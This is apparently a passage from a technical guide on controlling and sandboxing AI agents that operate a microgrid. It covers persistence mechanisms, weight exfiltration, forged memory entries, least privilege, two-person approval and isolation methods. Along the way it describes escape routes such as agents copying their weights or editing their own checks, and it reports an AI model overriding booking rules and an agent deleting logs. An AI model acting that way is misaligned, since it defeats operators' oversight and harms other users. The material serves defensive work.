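| Scheduled jobs | They run a program at a set time or after a set event | The jobs of every account, not only the administrator's |
| Start-up scripts | They run commands when the machine starts or somebody logs in | The contents of each script and who can change it |
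| Stored keys and tokens | They let whoever holds them log in again | What each one opens, who holds it, when it expires and when somebody last used it |
| Container images | A platform uses them as templates to create fresh copies of a program | The hash of each image and who can replace it |
| Cloud functions | A cloud provider runs these small programs when a set event occurs | Every function in every cloud account, with the event that triggers it |
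| The agent's memory files | The harness loads notes and old sessions into the next prompt | The contents of each file, what wrote it and when it last changed |

Keys and tokens (pieces of data that a program presents instead of a password) never appear in a list of processes. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, warns that AI systems create service accounts, keys and tokens that are often missing from the inventories response teams rely on. When somebody misuses one, the team can't tell what it gives access to or what will stop working if they cancel it. He recommends giving each one a human owner who understands both the technology and the work it supports, and testing the procedure for cancelling it.

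Saul gives no figures, so it is hard to know how common the problem is, but others have noticed it too. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop discussed stronger control of the accounts, credentials and permissions that agents use.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a trusted registry of agents, which the operator regularly compares with the agents running. Systems should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry. This is better than waiting for an audit, because an unlisted key fails the first time somebody tries it. Checking the registry doesn't help when the wrong person holds a listed key, which is one reason the agencies also prefer credentials that expire when the job is complete.

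An operator who checks only running processes can miss altered container images and cloud functions. A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and the platform that manages it will often replace a stopped container with a new copy from the image. If somebody has altered the image, every new copy includes the alteration. Cloud functions don't run on the operator's server, so the server's process list can look normal while a function in a forgotten cloud account still has a working key.

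Memory files are the least familiar class because they contain ordinary text and no program. Li and colleagues forged session entries that three coding tools loaded as though the user had written them, so an auditor has to read these files as well as hash them. Most security software would not flag a note such as "the night shift approved a wider range for Battery 7." The microgrid agent reads fresh values from all 400 sensor points in every run, so it may not need notes, and turning off the memory feature would be simpler than auditing it.

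Some persistence mechanisms exist in other organisations' systems. TechRadar's contributor adds to the search new OAuth applications (programs that a user has allowed into an account without sharing the password), webhooks (standing instructions to send a message elsewhere when a given event occurs), published software packages, and notes left for other agents. A microgrid agent with no internet access shouldn't have any of these. For an agent that works in cloud services, the auditor would need each provider's records to find them.

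### Copies of the weights and unmonitored inference

In their October 2026 practices, NIST, NSA and CISA ask operators to pay particular attention to two channels, copied weights and unmonitored inference, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. If an agent copied its own weights to another computer and ran them there, stopping the original process would leave the copy running.

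RAND is concerned with theft because stolen weights let an attacker directly use a developer's most valuable work. Secrecy matters little for a small model that anyone can download. For the microgrid, the larger worry would be a copy that can still reach the proposal queue.

The team records every place where the weights should exist, such as the machine that runs the model, one backup and the test replica. It then searches its storage for other copies. A search by hash finds only exact copies, because a compressed or converted file has a different hash, so the team also looks for unexpectedly large files and checks which accounts have read the originals. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024) and its partners advise letting only a set of privileged users access the weights and requiring two people to act together.

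A large model is harder to copy over a network unnoticed. Suppose the microgrid's model has 8 billion weights of 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes. The machine that runs it normally sends out only short answers and log entries, perhaps 20 megabytes a day, so one copy equals 800 days of normal traffic. An alarm on the total amount sent is better than one on speed alone, because a slow transfer could finish without triggering a speed alarm. Neither alarm would detect someone removing a backup disk.

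The inventory should also contain the hash of each approved copy, so that auditors can detect a substitution. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that allied security agencies warn of malware embedded in weights and hidden backdoors in models. A matching hash can't rule these out, because the approved copy may already contain them.

The team can find unmonitored inference by comparing the number of calls the harness makes to the model with the number recorded by the machine that runs it. If the harness runs 288 times a day and calls the model 6 times per run, it makes 1,728 calls. If the machine recorded 1,740, someone has to explain the other 12, which may be an engineer's tests. When a vendor hosts the model, its usage records or bill can provide the independent count. This comparison won't reveal a copy running on a different machine, so the team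 also has to know which computers could run the model and what they are doing.

### Looking from inside and from outside

The quickest way to list processes is to run a command on the machine itself. The command gets the list from the kernel. If somebody has altered the command or the kernel, the output can leave out a process, a file or a connection. Software that hides things in this way is called a rootkit. Reinstalling the command won't help if the kernel has been altered, because the new copy gets its list from the same kernel.

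Staff also can't confirm what is running by asking the agent what it has started. TechRadar's contributor advises treating what an agent says about itself as a claim and relying on records that the agent didn't write. Even an honest answer could be incomplete, because the model receives only the text that the harness passes to it.

Staff can instead inspect the machine from outside. They can copy its storage as a disk image and read the copy on a clean computer, without using the suspect kernel. This can reveal altered programs, hidden files and start-up entries. But a disk image doesn't include processes that exist only in memory, and staff need the key if the disk is encrypted.

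A hypervisor is the software that runs several virtual computers on one physical machine. Staff can pause a virtual server, read its memory from the hypervisor and reconstruct the list of processes. The tool that does this relies on exactly how that version of the kernel arranges its data, so a kernel update can break it. The hypervisor also has to be trustworthy, and many older industrial machines don't run on one.

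Network equipment can record every connection that passes through it, regardless of what the server reports. It can't normally identify the process responsible or read encrypted contents, and it can't detect a process that sends nothing.

Each method misses something, so comparing their results is the most informative step. A process that appears in the hypervisor's list but not in the server's own is strong evidence of tampering, provided staff took both lists at nearly the same moment. On the microgrid, they could do this by pausing the server for a few seconds between two of the agent's runs. Pausing a controller that balances a generator could be unsafe, so staff may only be able to inspect it safely from the network.

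### Application allowlisting and measured boot

Comparing processes with a baseline finds an unwanted program after it has started. Application allowlisting tries to stop it from starting by having the operating system refuse to run any program that isn't on an approved list. A CISA advisory recommends using baselines this way instead of only blocking programs already known to be bad. Allowlisting suits a microgrid server better than an office laptop because the server should run the same programs for months.

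The list can identify a program by its location, its publisher's digital signature or its hash. Location is a weak check, because anyone who can write to an approved folder can put another program there. A signature shows who published a program, but relying on it may also allow an old version with a known flaw. A hash matches only one file, so staff have to add new hashes with every update. For a server that rarely changes, the extra work seems worthwhile.

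Allowlisting works much less well against misuse of approved programs. An intruder can use the administration tools already on a machine instead of bringing new ones, which CISA and its partners call "living off the land." The agencies had seen Chinese and Russian state-sponsored groups do this to keep access to critical infrastructure. The tools have valid hashes and signatures, and the agencies say people often wrongly assume that a legitimate administrator's tool is safe for everyone to run. The agencies recommend restricting who may use such tools, recording their use and raising an alert when it differs from the permitted pattern.

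An AI agent widens this gap. The allowlist has to include the harness and every tool it uses, and if one of those tools can run any command, the allowlist permits far more than its length suggests. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend a separate allowlist of the agent's tools and their versions. They also warn that some tools and agents load new packages while running, which can change their behavior without anyone installing a program.

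Measured boot addresses an earlier stage, before the operating system can check anything. When the computer starts, a small piece of built-in software computes the hash of the next component before running it. That component does the same for the one after it, until the kernel has loaded. Each hash goes to a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which combines it with the value it already holds:

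new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Each result depends on all the earlier ones, so a change to any component changes the final value. Software that loads later can add to the value but can't set it back to an approved one without restarting the machine.

In a process called remote attestation, a separate computer then sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns that number and its stored value with a digital signature. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. If the stored value differs from the approved one, staff know that something in the start-up sequence has changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove in a similar way that they are running unmodified code.

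Measured boot doesn't stop an altered component from running, although a related feature, secure boot, refuses components without an approved signature. Measured boot normally covers only the start-up sequence, so it would miss a process that began an hour later, an edited memory file or an attack on the running kernel. Linux can extend the measurements to programs and chosen files as the system opens them, but every update changes the expected values. On industrial equipment, the result may also be old. If the microgrid's server last restarted in March, a correct value in October shows only that it started properly in March.

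### Eleven processes that don't match

Suppose the microgrid team takes a snapshot during one of the agent's runs and finds 142 processes, which matches the hypervisor's list. Of these, 131 are in the baseline and 11 aren't. The baseline has 138 entries, so 7 expected processes also appear to be missing.

Eight of the 11 come from a vendor's update the previous night. Seven are new versions of approved programs, which explains the 7 missing entries. Staff check that somebody authorised the update and compare the hashes with a list they get from the vendor through another route, not from the server. They also test the new versions on the replica. A second person then approves the new entries, and the team keeps the old ones in case it has to restore the old versions. If the update changed the harness, the authorising official's conditions may require a further review.

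The eighth process is a new helper program from the vendor that contacts the vendor's servers every hour to look for further updates. The program is genuine, but the team keeps it out of the baseline because nobody at the base agreed to it and it opens an internet connection from a machine that controls generators. The team turns it off and asks the vendor for a version of the software without it.

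Two more processes belong to a remote-support tool that an administrator uses. The team calls the administrator and checks the answer against the work order, the login time and the parent process, because the displayed name alone doesn't show that a process is legitimate. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the NSA and other agencies warned of attackers who disguised scripts as legitimate monitoring tools while targeting industrial controllers. If the administrator confirms the work and has finished, the team removes the tool. If the base needs it regularly, the team can add it to the baseline for one account during agreed hours, with an alert at any other time. If the administrator knows nothing about it, the team groups both processes with the unknown one.

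That last process has no owner, no reason and no matching update. It could be a technician's forgotten test program, but staff treat it as an incident until somebody shows otherwise. They don't kill it immediately, because that would erase its memory contents and might trigger a restart. Saul also warns that hurried containment can do more damage than the attacker.

Staff instead stop accepting the agent's proposals, so that the separate control equipment runs the generators on standard settings. They use controls outside the server to block the process's network connections, and they save the memory and disk through the hypervisor. They also suspend the agent's two passwords because the process may have read them and, as ExecutiveGov notes, isolating one machine may not contain an agent with access to other services.

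Staff then search the base's other machines for the same hash and check every class of persistence mechanism to find what started the process. If its parent is the harness, they examine what the agent read just before the process started, because the process would look the same whether the agent followed an injected instruction or acted without one. They remove the process only once they know what would restart it.

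## Giving the AI the fewest permissions it can work with

Once the team knows what is running, it has to decide what each program may do. The usual rule is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also gives auditors fewer programs to examine when a privilege is misused, because fewer programs have it.

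Saltzer and Schroeder set out a related principle, separation of privilege, and credited the idea to the computer scientist Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust can then open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

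They also advised designers to start from no access and add permissions one at a time. Somebody will notice a forgotten permission because the program stops working, but everything appears normal when a designer forgets to forbid something.

### Setting limits when the next action is unknown

Least privilege is easiest to apply to a program that does one thing. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an Android app, whose developer chooses its permissions in advance. An analyst can read the app's code to check that it needs each permission, but an agent has no code that would show which permissions it needs.

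The team can still list what the agent's job could legitimately require. The microgrid agent has to read 400 sensor points and propose set-points for 12 machines, and it can do this in any order and for any reason within those limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names five levels at which to set such limits. The right-hand column applies them to the microgrid.

| Level | What it limits | Limit for the microgrid agent |
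|---|---|---|
| Tool inventory | The tools the agent can see | One tool for reading sensors and one for submitting proposals |
| Invocation | Whether the current step needs the tool | No proposal until the current round's readings have arrived |
| Argument | The object, amount or address in a request | The 12 named machines, each within its permitted range |
| Data | How much of a tool's output goes back to the model | The 400 readings, without free-text remarks |
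| Delegation | What a sub-agent (an agent that another agent starts) may do | No sub-agents |

For equipment, limits on the arguments each tool accepts usually matter most. A team that restricts only which tools the agent can use could give it a single, harmless-sounding tool called "submit proposal" that accepts any output for any machine on the base.

### One identity for each agent

Organisations often run several programs under one shared service account because it is easier to set up. Each program then has every permission that any of them needs, and the log shows only the shared name. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions a principal and define it as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". Programs that share an account are a single principal, so nobody can tell from the log which of them took an action.

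The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore want each agent to have a separate identity with its own cryptographic keys or certificate. The agent's server holds a private key, ideally in its TPM chip, and other services hold the matching public key. When the agent connects, the server proves that it holds the private key by signing a random number, much as in remote attestation. The agencies recommend that the other service prove its identity in the same way. Because the key identifies only the server and its software, the team still needs the hashes in the baseline to detect a swapped model.

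On the microgrid, the monitor and the test replica each need their own identity, as do the harness and the log writer. The replica's identity has no access to the live proposal queue, so a test can't affect a real generator.

A separate identity doesn't help much if its permissions are too broad. In a scenario the agencies invented, a company gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts and never reviews that access again. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request. The tool should have had its own identity, with narrower permissions than the agent's.

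Sub-agents can have the same problem. Li and colleagues found in tests of coding tools that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that agents delegate permissions without approval only if the grant expires at a set time and the system records who gave which permissions to whom.

Permissions that seem safe for each agent may also be dangerous together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes analysing how several agents' permissions combine before deploying the agents. Suppose the base adds a maintenance agent that can edit the equipment register, and the range check takes each generator's rated output from that register. The maintenance agent can't submit set-points and the microgrid agent can't change ratings, so a review of either agent alone would miss that together they could get an unsafe set-point past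 the check.

### Short-lived credentials outside the agent's reach

The microgrid's harness uses two stored passwords, which work until somebody changes or cancels them. A separate program called a credential broker could issue temporary tokens instead. At the start of each run, the harness would prove its identity to the broker and receive one token for reading the sensor database and another for adding to the proposal queue. A run takes about 40 seconds, so both tokens could expire after 60, which would give anyone who copied one at most a minute to use it.

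The system is safer still if the harness never receives the tokens. The harness can send its request to the broker, which checks it, adds the token and forwards it to the database. The token then can't end up in the prompt, the saved session or a carelessly written log.

Short lifetimes protect against copied credentials, but an intruder who controls the harness can request new tokens in every run. Short lifetimes also create new ways for the system to fail. If two servers' clocks differ by 90 seconds, a 60-second token may appear to have expired before it arrives. If the broker fails, the agent can't work, so the generators need standard settings to fall back on. The broker also becomes a core operation and needs the same protection as the others. Staff need a separate procedure for cancelling credentials in an emergency, when even a minute may be too long to wait for a token to expire.

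The database and queue should check permission on every request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that if a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old "allow" decision after circumstances have changed. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a similar warning in 1975 about remembering the results of permission checks.

### Reading, adding, changing and deleting

Read access to the microgrid's sensor data may reveal when the base is short of fuel, and write access to the proposal queue may let someone cause a blackout. But many systems give an agent both permissions through a single login.

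The agencies suggest separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator". On the microgrid, one process could read the database and pass the 400 numbers to the model, and another could submit the model's 12 numbers to the queue. The first process then couldn't submit a set-point directly, even if it had an error. A false reading could still lead the model to propose a bad set-point, so the range check is still needed.

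"Write access" is too broad a category. The microgrid agent needs to add proposals, but it doesn't need to change or delete earlier ones, which staff may want to examine later. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report of an August 2026 case in which an AI assistant altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The user hadn't explicitly approved this way of getting the booking. An assistant that could add and cancel only its own user's bookings could not have removed the other customer.

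### Limits that the owner of a file can't lift

On an ordinary Linux server, a file's owner decides who may read or change it, which is called discretionary access control. If the harness's account owns the settings file, making it read-only achieves little, because the account can make it writable again.

Under mandatory access control, a central policy sets limits that file owners can't change. SELinux, which the NSA originally developed, adds this to the Linux kernel. It gives every process and file a label, called a type. The policy lists what a process of one type may do to a file of another, and the kernel refuses everything else. A simplified rule for the microgrid would be:

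allow agent_t grid_settings_t : file { open read };

A process of type agent_t may open and read files of type grid_settings_t. No rule allows it to write to them, so the kernel blocks any write, even if the process's account owns the files. The kernel also checks the ordinary permissions, and an action must pass both checks.

SELinux can be installed and still protect very little. In permissive mode, it logs forbidden actions without stopping them. Common default policies also mainly cover well-known services, so a custom harness may run almost unrestricted until somebody writes a policy for it. An auditor should ask which mode is on and which SELinux type the harness runs under, then watch a forbidden test write to confirm that the system refuses it.

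SELinux also can't check the content of a message. It treats a set-point at 40 per cent of a generator's rating the same as one at 140 per cent, because both go through the same connection, so the team still needs the range check for set-points. A sandbox can add limits on the system functions the agent uses.

### No write access to core operations

The agent's identity must have no write access to its harness, settings, schedule, logs, monitors or permission policy, and every change to these must require two people. This rule extends Anderson's tamper-proof requirement beyond the permission check to these core operations. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend parts of this rule, namely barring agents from changing their own privileges and keeping them in areas with no write access to logs. The two-person requirement applies the principle of separation of privilege.

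Some popular agents break this rule by design. Pirch and colleagues tested four open-source agents, including the personal assistant OpenClaw. In all four, the code that controlled access to files ran at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. Such agents can also install new skills, and some can modify their own code. That may be convenient in a personal assistant, but an infrastructure operator would no longer know whether the approved version was running.

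The agencies describe another hypothetical case, in which an agent installs security updates and has broad write access to files. An insider asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent installs the update and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both, although the insider has no authority over the logs. If the agent had only the permissions it needed to install updates, the deletion would fail no matter who asked for it.

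Checking the rule takes more than looking at the permissions on each file. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an auditor who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could access a file has to check whether he has access now, whether he may change who has access, whether he may change who may change that, and so on.

For an agent, the auditor can start with W₀, the set of everything its identity can write to, and extend it step by step:

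Wₙ₊₁ = Wₙ plus everything writable by a program that runs or obeys something in Wₙ without checking it

The auditor repeats this until the set stops growing. If the set then contains a core operation, the rule has failed. Suppose the microgrid agent saves its daily report in a shared folder, and a maintenance job with administrator's privileges runs every script it finds there. The agent can't edit its settings directly, but it could change almost anything on the server by saving a script for that job to run. The team should make the job run only approved scripts from a folder that the agent can't write to.

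To meet the two-person requirement, one engineer can write a change and another can review it. A deployment program with its own identity installs the change only if both have signed it, and neither engineer can edit the live files directly. Two accounts belonging to one person don't meet the requirement. The agent may draft a change, but it can't count as one of the two people.

A second reviewer helps only if they check the change themselves. If each engineer misses a harmful change one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss it one time in 100. If the second approves whatever the first has signed, the rate stays at one in ten.

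A base may have only one engineer on duty at night, so one person should be able to stop the agent or remove a permission. Adding a permission, or turning off a log or monitor, should still require two people.

### Can anyone write narrow permissions for a general-purpose agent?

The microgrid agent does the same job 288 times a day, so fixed permissions suit it. A general-purpose agent might summarise a report in the morning and edit a database in the afternoon, so fixed permissions would have to cover both jobs all day. The alternative is to grant permissions for each task and withdraw them when the task ends.

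Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user asking an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. The system could clear the agent's context (the text it has accumulated) before working out the new permissions, but the agent would lose useful information. If the system keeps the context, untrusted text in it might influence which permissions the agent gets.

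Researchers disagree about whether software can work out well enough which permissions an agent needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) concludes that this is feasible. Companies give people permissions by job role because nobody could reset them for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can calculate the permissions when it assigns the work. An agent can't misuse a credential that the system never issued, so this protection should hold even as agents become more capable.

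That argument is convincing for the credentials the system withholds, but it doesn't establish that the system will withhold the right ones. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that the estimate of the permissions a task needs can be too narrow or too broad. *Authorization Architectures* adds that a task's wording can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for wider permissions than the user intended. Software that reads the task to decide on permissions could therefore be manipulated in the same way as the agent.

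The available credentials may also be too coarse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* gives the example of an older type of access token with a permission called "repo". This permission lets an agent use about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, in every code repository the user can access. An operator who used this token would gain little from even a perfect estimate of what a task needs.

Agents don't reliably choose the least powerful tool on their own. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites tests of 11 agents across 544 scenarios, in which six agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) looks at two remedies. One adds instructions to the prompt, such as to retry a tool at the same privilege level before moving to a higher one. The other trains the model to tolerate temporary failures and use higher privileges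 only as a last resort.

Training an agent to use only the authority each task requires appears to help somewhat. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model (4 billion parameters) this way. In a study with 400 tasks, the training reduced cases of excess authority by 6.99 percentage points, and the model kept its earlier abilities. They conclude that such training is a useful extra layer but doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

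The field also lacks an agreed way to compare these systems. A system that refuses every request would stop every attack, so *Authorization Architectures* calls for researchers to measure wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

Task-based permissions make the most sense when somebody can describe the task precisely and the service can enforce that description. The GitLab comment meets both conditions, but "keep the base running smoothly" doesn't meet the first. For infrastructure, it seems wiser to use several narrow agents with fixed permissions than one general-purpose agent whose permissions depend on software correctly interpreting each request.

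### Approval by habit

Some actions are too serious to leave to permissions alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person approve high-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting important records, before the agent takes them. The designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that misjudged an action could also wrongly decide that it didn't need approval.

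People who approve hundreds of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. If the duty engineer had to approve each of the microgrid's 288 daily rounds and spent two minutes on each, approvals alone would take 9.6 hours a day. If one round in 10,000 contained a dangerous proposal, the engineer would see one every 35 days on average, after thousands of harmless ones. If the engineer then approved it without reading it, the records would still show that a person had approved the action.

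People are more likely to give requests proper attention when they are rare. The microgrid's software could accept small changes within a tested range and request approval only for those that would disconnect a building or leave a battery nearly empty. People should set that range, under the two-person requirement, because making it too wide removes the check and making it too narrow again produces too many requests to review properly.

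An approval request has to show what the action will do. Li and colleagues found that a model used to check permissions received text that the agent controlled. A person who reads only the agent's summary is relying on such text too, so the approval screen should take the machine's name, current output and proposed output from the control software. Approval should cover only that exact action and expire after a short time. If nobody answers, the system should refuse the request and keep to its standard settings.

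A supervisor can check whether the engineers still read the requests. The supervisor can occasionally include a test request that they should refuse, with software to block it if they approve it. The supervisor can also measure how long they spend on each decision. If an engineer approves 50 requests in a row within two seconds each, the approvals provide very little protection.

### Reducing 60 permissions to 14

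Suppose the microgrid agent's identity has 60 permissions, mostly from the vendor's standard installation. The count leaves out what the operating system needs to run the harness, such as permission to read its program file. Over 90 days, the logs show that the agent used 14 permissions and left 46 unused. The team reviews them all:

| Permissions | Number | Used in 90 days | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
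| Propose a set-point, one for each generator and battery | 12 | Yes | Keep |
| Read the sensor database | 1 | Yes | Keep |
| Send a request to the model | 1 | Yes | Keep |
| Propose disconnecting non-essential buildings, propose reconnecting to the public grid, read the fuel depot's stock | 3 | No | Keep as time-limited emergency grants |
| Write to the harness, settings, schedule, logs, monitors and permission policy | 6 | No | Remove |
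| Use other systems on the base, such as email and building access | 22 | No | Remove |
| Run tools left over from installation and testing | 15 | No | Remove |

The team removes 43 permissions, or 72 per cent of the original 60. In normal operation, the agent has the remaining 14.

The three emergency grants are off by default. Two people approve in advance what each grant allows, and the duty engineer can turn one on during a power cut without further approval. A grant expires after four hours unless the engineer renews it, and every use raises an alert. The team has to test the grants with the public grid disconnected, because they are useless if the broker that issues them has lost power.

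Use alone doesn't justify keeping a permission. The agent may have chosen a powerful tool when a weaker one would have worked, or an intruder may have used its identity during the 90 days. If the agent had used its permission to write to the settings, the team would still remove that permission and would also investigate its use. The permissions the team keeps may also be too broad. If the database permission covers 2,000 sensor points and the agent needs only 400, the team should limit the permission to those 400.

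A 90-day window can also miss permissions that the agent will need later. A review from June to August would include no winter heating. The window may also miss an annual generator test, or a backup server that takes over only when the main one fails. The logs may have gaps too, particularly if they record changes but not reads.

Rare events are the hardest to cover. If the public grid fails at random, once a year on average, the chance that a 90-day window contains no failure is e^(−90/365), or about 78 per cent. Even over a full year, the chance of seeing no failure is 37 per cent. The team found the three emergency permissions by reading the base's emergency plan and asking the engineers who had worked through earlier power cuts.

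The team can also experiment. *PRISM* (2026) notes that methods based on past use don't work for a newly deployed agent, which has no records. It proposes withdrawing tools and observing whether the agent can still complete its task. For a single tool, the idea can be written as:

need for a tool = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

If the agent succeeds in 98 per cent of trials with a tool and 97 per cent without it, it probably doesn't need the tool, provided there were enough trials to trust such a small difference. Testing every combination of 60 permissions would take 2⁶⁰ trials, more than a billion billion, so *PRISM* tests a selection and trains a model to estimate the rest. The microgrid team could run a smaller version on its replica and include a simulated power cut, because a tool that makes no difference in normal operation may be essential in an emergency.

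Saltzer and Schroeder considered a wrongly refused request a safe failure because somebody would notice it quickly. On a microgrid, somebody could notice it during a power cut, when the refused action is needed to keep the hospital's lights on. The team should therefore switch off the 37 unused permissions outside the core operations for a trial period before deleting them, and keep a record that lets two people quickly restore any of them. It should remove the six core-operation permissions immediately, since no emergency requires the agent to rewrite its own limits. The team should repeat the review whenever the vendor supplies a new model, because that model may use different tools for the same job.

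## Choosing and building the sandbox

The microgrid agent's 14 permissions limit it only if it has no other way to act. A flaw in the harness or in an approved tool could let it start a program that bypasses the permission checks. Engineers therefore run agents in a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions that any program inside it can access.

### The confinement problem

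Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run an untrusted program so that it can't pass information to anyone except its caller. His example is a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's service. The customer can tell from wrong results that the service did its job badly, but will generally see no sign that it leaked the data.

Lampson sorted leaks by the channel that carries them:

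- Storage channels are files and other stored data that the service can write and an outsider can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce, such as its bill.
- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended as communication, such as how much the service slows down the computer.

A ban on calling any other program would stop the leaks, but Lampson thought it impractical because even a harmless-looking request to the operating system can carry information. He proposed several weaker rules. The program must not retain information between calls. Any program it calls must be trusted or also confined. The customer must determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system must enforce this, for example by slowing the program down. Enforcement could take substantial resources, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage might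 only limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

The microgrid team can work out a similar limit for a legitimate channel, the proposal queue. Suppose the queue accepts only whole percentages from 0 to 100. Each set-point has 101 possible values and can carry at most log₂ 101, or about 6.7 bits. Twelve set-points in each of 288 daily rounds can carry about 23,000 bits a day, just under 3 kilobytes. At that rate, sending the model's 16 gigabytes of weights through the queue would take about 15,000 years, but sending a 256-bit key would take only four rounds. A narrow output therefore protects the weights well but does little to protect passwords, which the team has to keep out of the sandbox.

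Lampson was concerned with secrecy. A sandbox, like Anderson's reference monitor, can't stop a harmful set-point that is within the permitted range.

### Where each boundary lies

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) classifies sandboxes by where their boundary lies: inside a kernel shared with the host (the computer the sandbox runs on), inside the software that runs a programming language, or between two separate kernels.

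Containers share the host's kernel and use Linux namespaces to give a process its own view of part of the system. A process namespace hides all outside processes from a program, and a network namespace can leave the program with no outside connection. Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes may use. Docker and similar systems combine namespaces and cgroups with a file image. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) points out that the shared kernel is a weakness, because a bug in it affects every container.

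Seccomp is a Linux feature that filters system calls. A process can use seccomp to give up the calls it doesn't need, for itself and for everything it starts, and the kernel then refuses them. A basic seccomp filter can't check which file a program is asking for, but Landlock, a newer Linux feature, can limit a process to listed folders and network ports.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two in a tool that runs without administrator privileges. The kernel enforces every rule that the user can set in advance. A supervisor program outside the sandbox makes decisions that depend on the individual request, such as whether to allow a connection to a particular destination. The sandboxed program might change the destination after the check, so the supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself. Sandlock refuses any request that it can't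 check safely. It also won't start on Linux versions older than 6.12, which lack some of the protections it depends on. That would exclude many industrial servers, which often run the same software for a decade.

gVisor, from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel runs as an ordinary program and intercepts every system call, so the sandboxed program never deals with the host's kernel directly. *Caging the Agents* describes its use in healthcare, where the aim was to keep an agent that runs a harmful command from reaching other containers or the host. gVisor has to imitate Linux, and Wang and Zheng note that some software-building tools depend on details of system calls that cause it trouble.

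WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs. The runtime that executes them gives them access to files and the network only through functions it provides. Pirch and colleagues found that IronClaw, one of the four agents they tested, runs some tools this way, with access only to a workspace folder and the web addresses on a permitted list. WebAssembly suits small tools written for the purpose. Existing software often needs changes before it will run as WebAssembly, if it runs at all.

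A virtual machine has its own kernel. A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, so it starts quickly and offers an attacker less code to exploit. Prasakis notes that Amazon runs customers' programs in Firecracker microVMs. An agent that took over the kernel inside a microVM would still have to get through the hypervisor to reach the host.

A boundary must also separate the agent from the software that supervises it. If both are in one virtual machine, an agent that takes over the machine also controls the checks and logs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent and its supervisor in separate "confidential" virtual machines, whose memory the processor protects even from the host's operating system. All the agent's files and connections pass through the supervisor's machine. The checks should continue to work even if the agent takes over its own virtual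 machine and the host. They would fail if the supervisor's machine, the processor or its built-in software had a serious flaw. Abdollahi and colleagues also acknowledge that covert channels remain, including timing and competition for shared hardware, similar to those Lampson described.

A separate computer shares no kernel, hypervisor or processor with other systems, which removes most covert channels, but its network connection still limits how isolated it is. Programs on the same computer share a kernel, so moving the agent and its log writer to the same new computer does not separate them.

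| Isolation | Shared with the host | Start-up time | Compatibility | What a single flaw could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container (namespaces and cgroups) | Kernel | About 300 ms for Docker, 30 ms for simpler tools | Most Linux programs | Kernel flaw: the host and every other container |
| Seccomp and Landlock | Kernel | About 6 ms for Sandlock | Most Linux programs, on a recent kernel | Kernel flaw: the host |
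| gVisor | Host kernel, behind a second kernel | About 200 ms | Some programs run slowly or not at all | Flaw in gVisor: a restricted process on the host |
| WebAssembly | Runtime's process and the kernel | Usually a few ms or less | Only programs compiled for it | Runtime flaw: everything its process can reach |
| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware | About 100 ms | Most Linux programs, on a processor that supports virtual machines | Guest kernel flaw: that microVM; hypervisor flaw: the host |
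| Separate computer | Network and power supply | A minute or more | Anything the computer can run | That computer and whatever it can reach |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng, except those for WebAssembly and a separate computer, which are general estimates. Wang and Zheng describe benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker, so the times for the other systems are rough.

### What isolation costs in speed

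Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a workstation with a six-core AMD processor, 8 gigabytes of memory and Linux 6.18. They first ran a trivial command 20 times and took the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, and Docker's total time was roughly 44 times Sandlock's.

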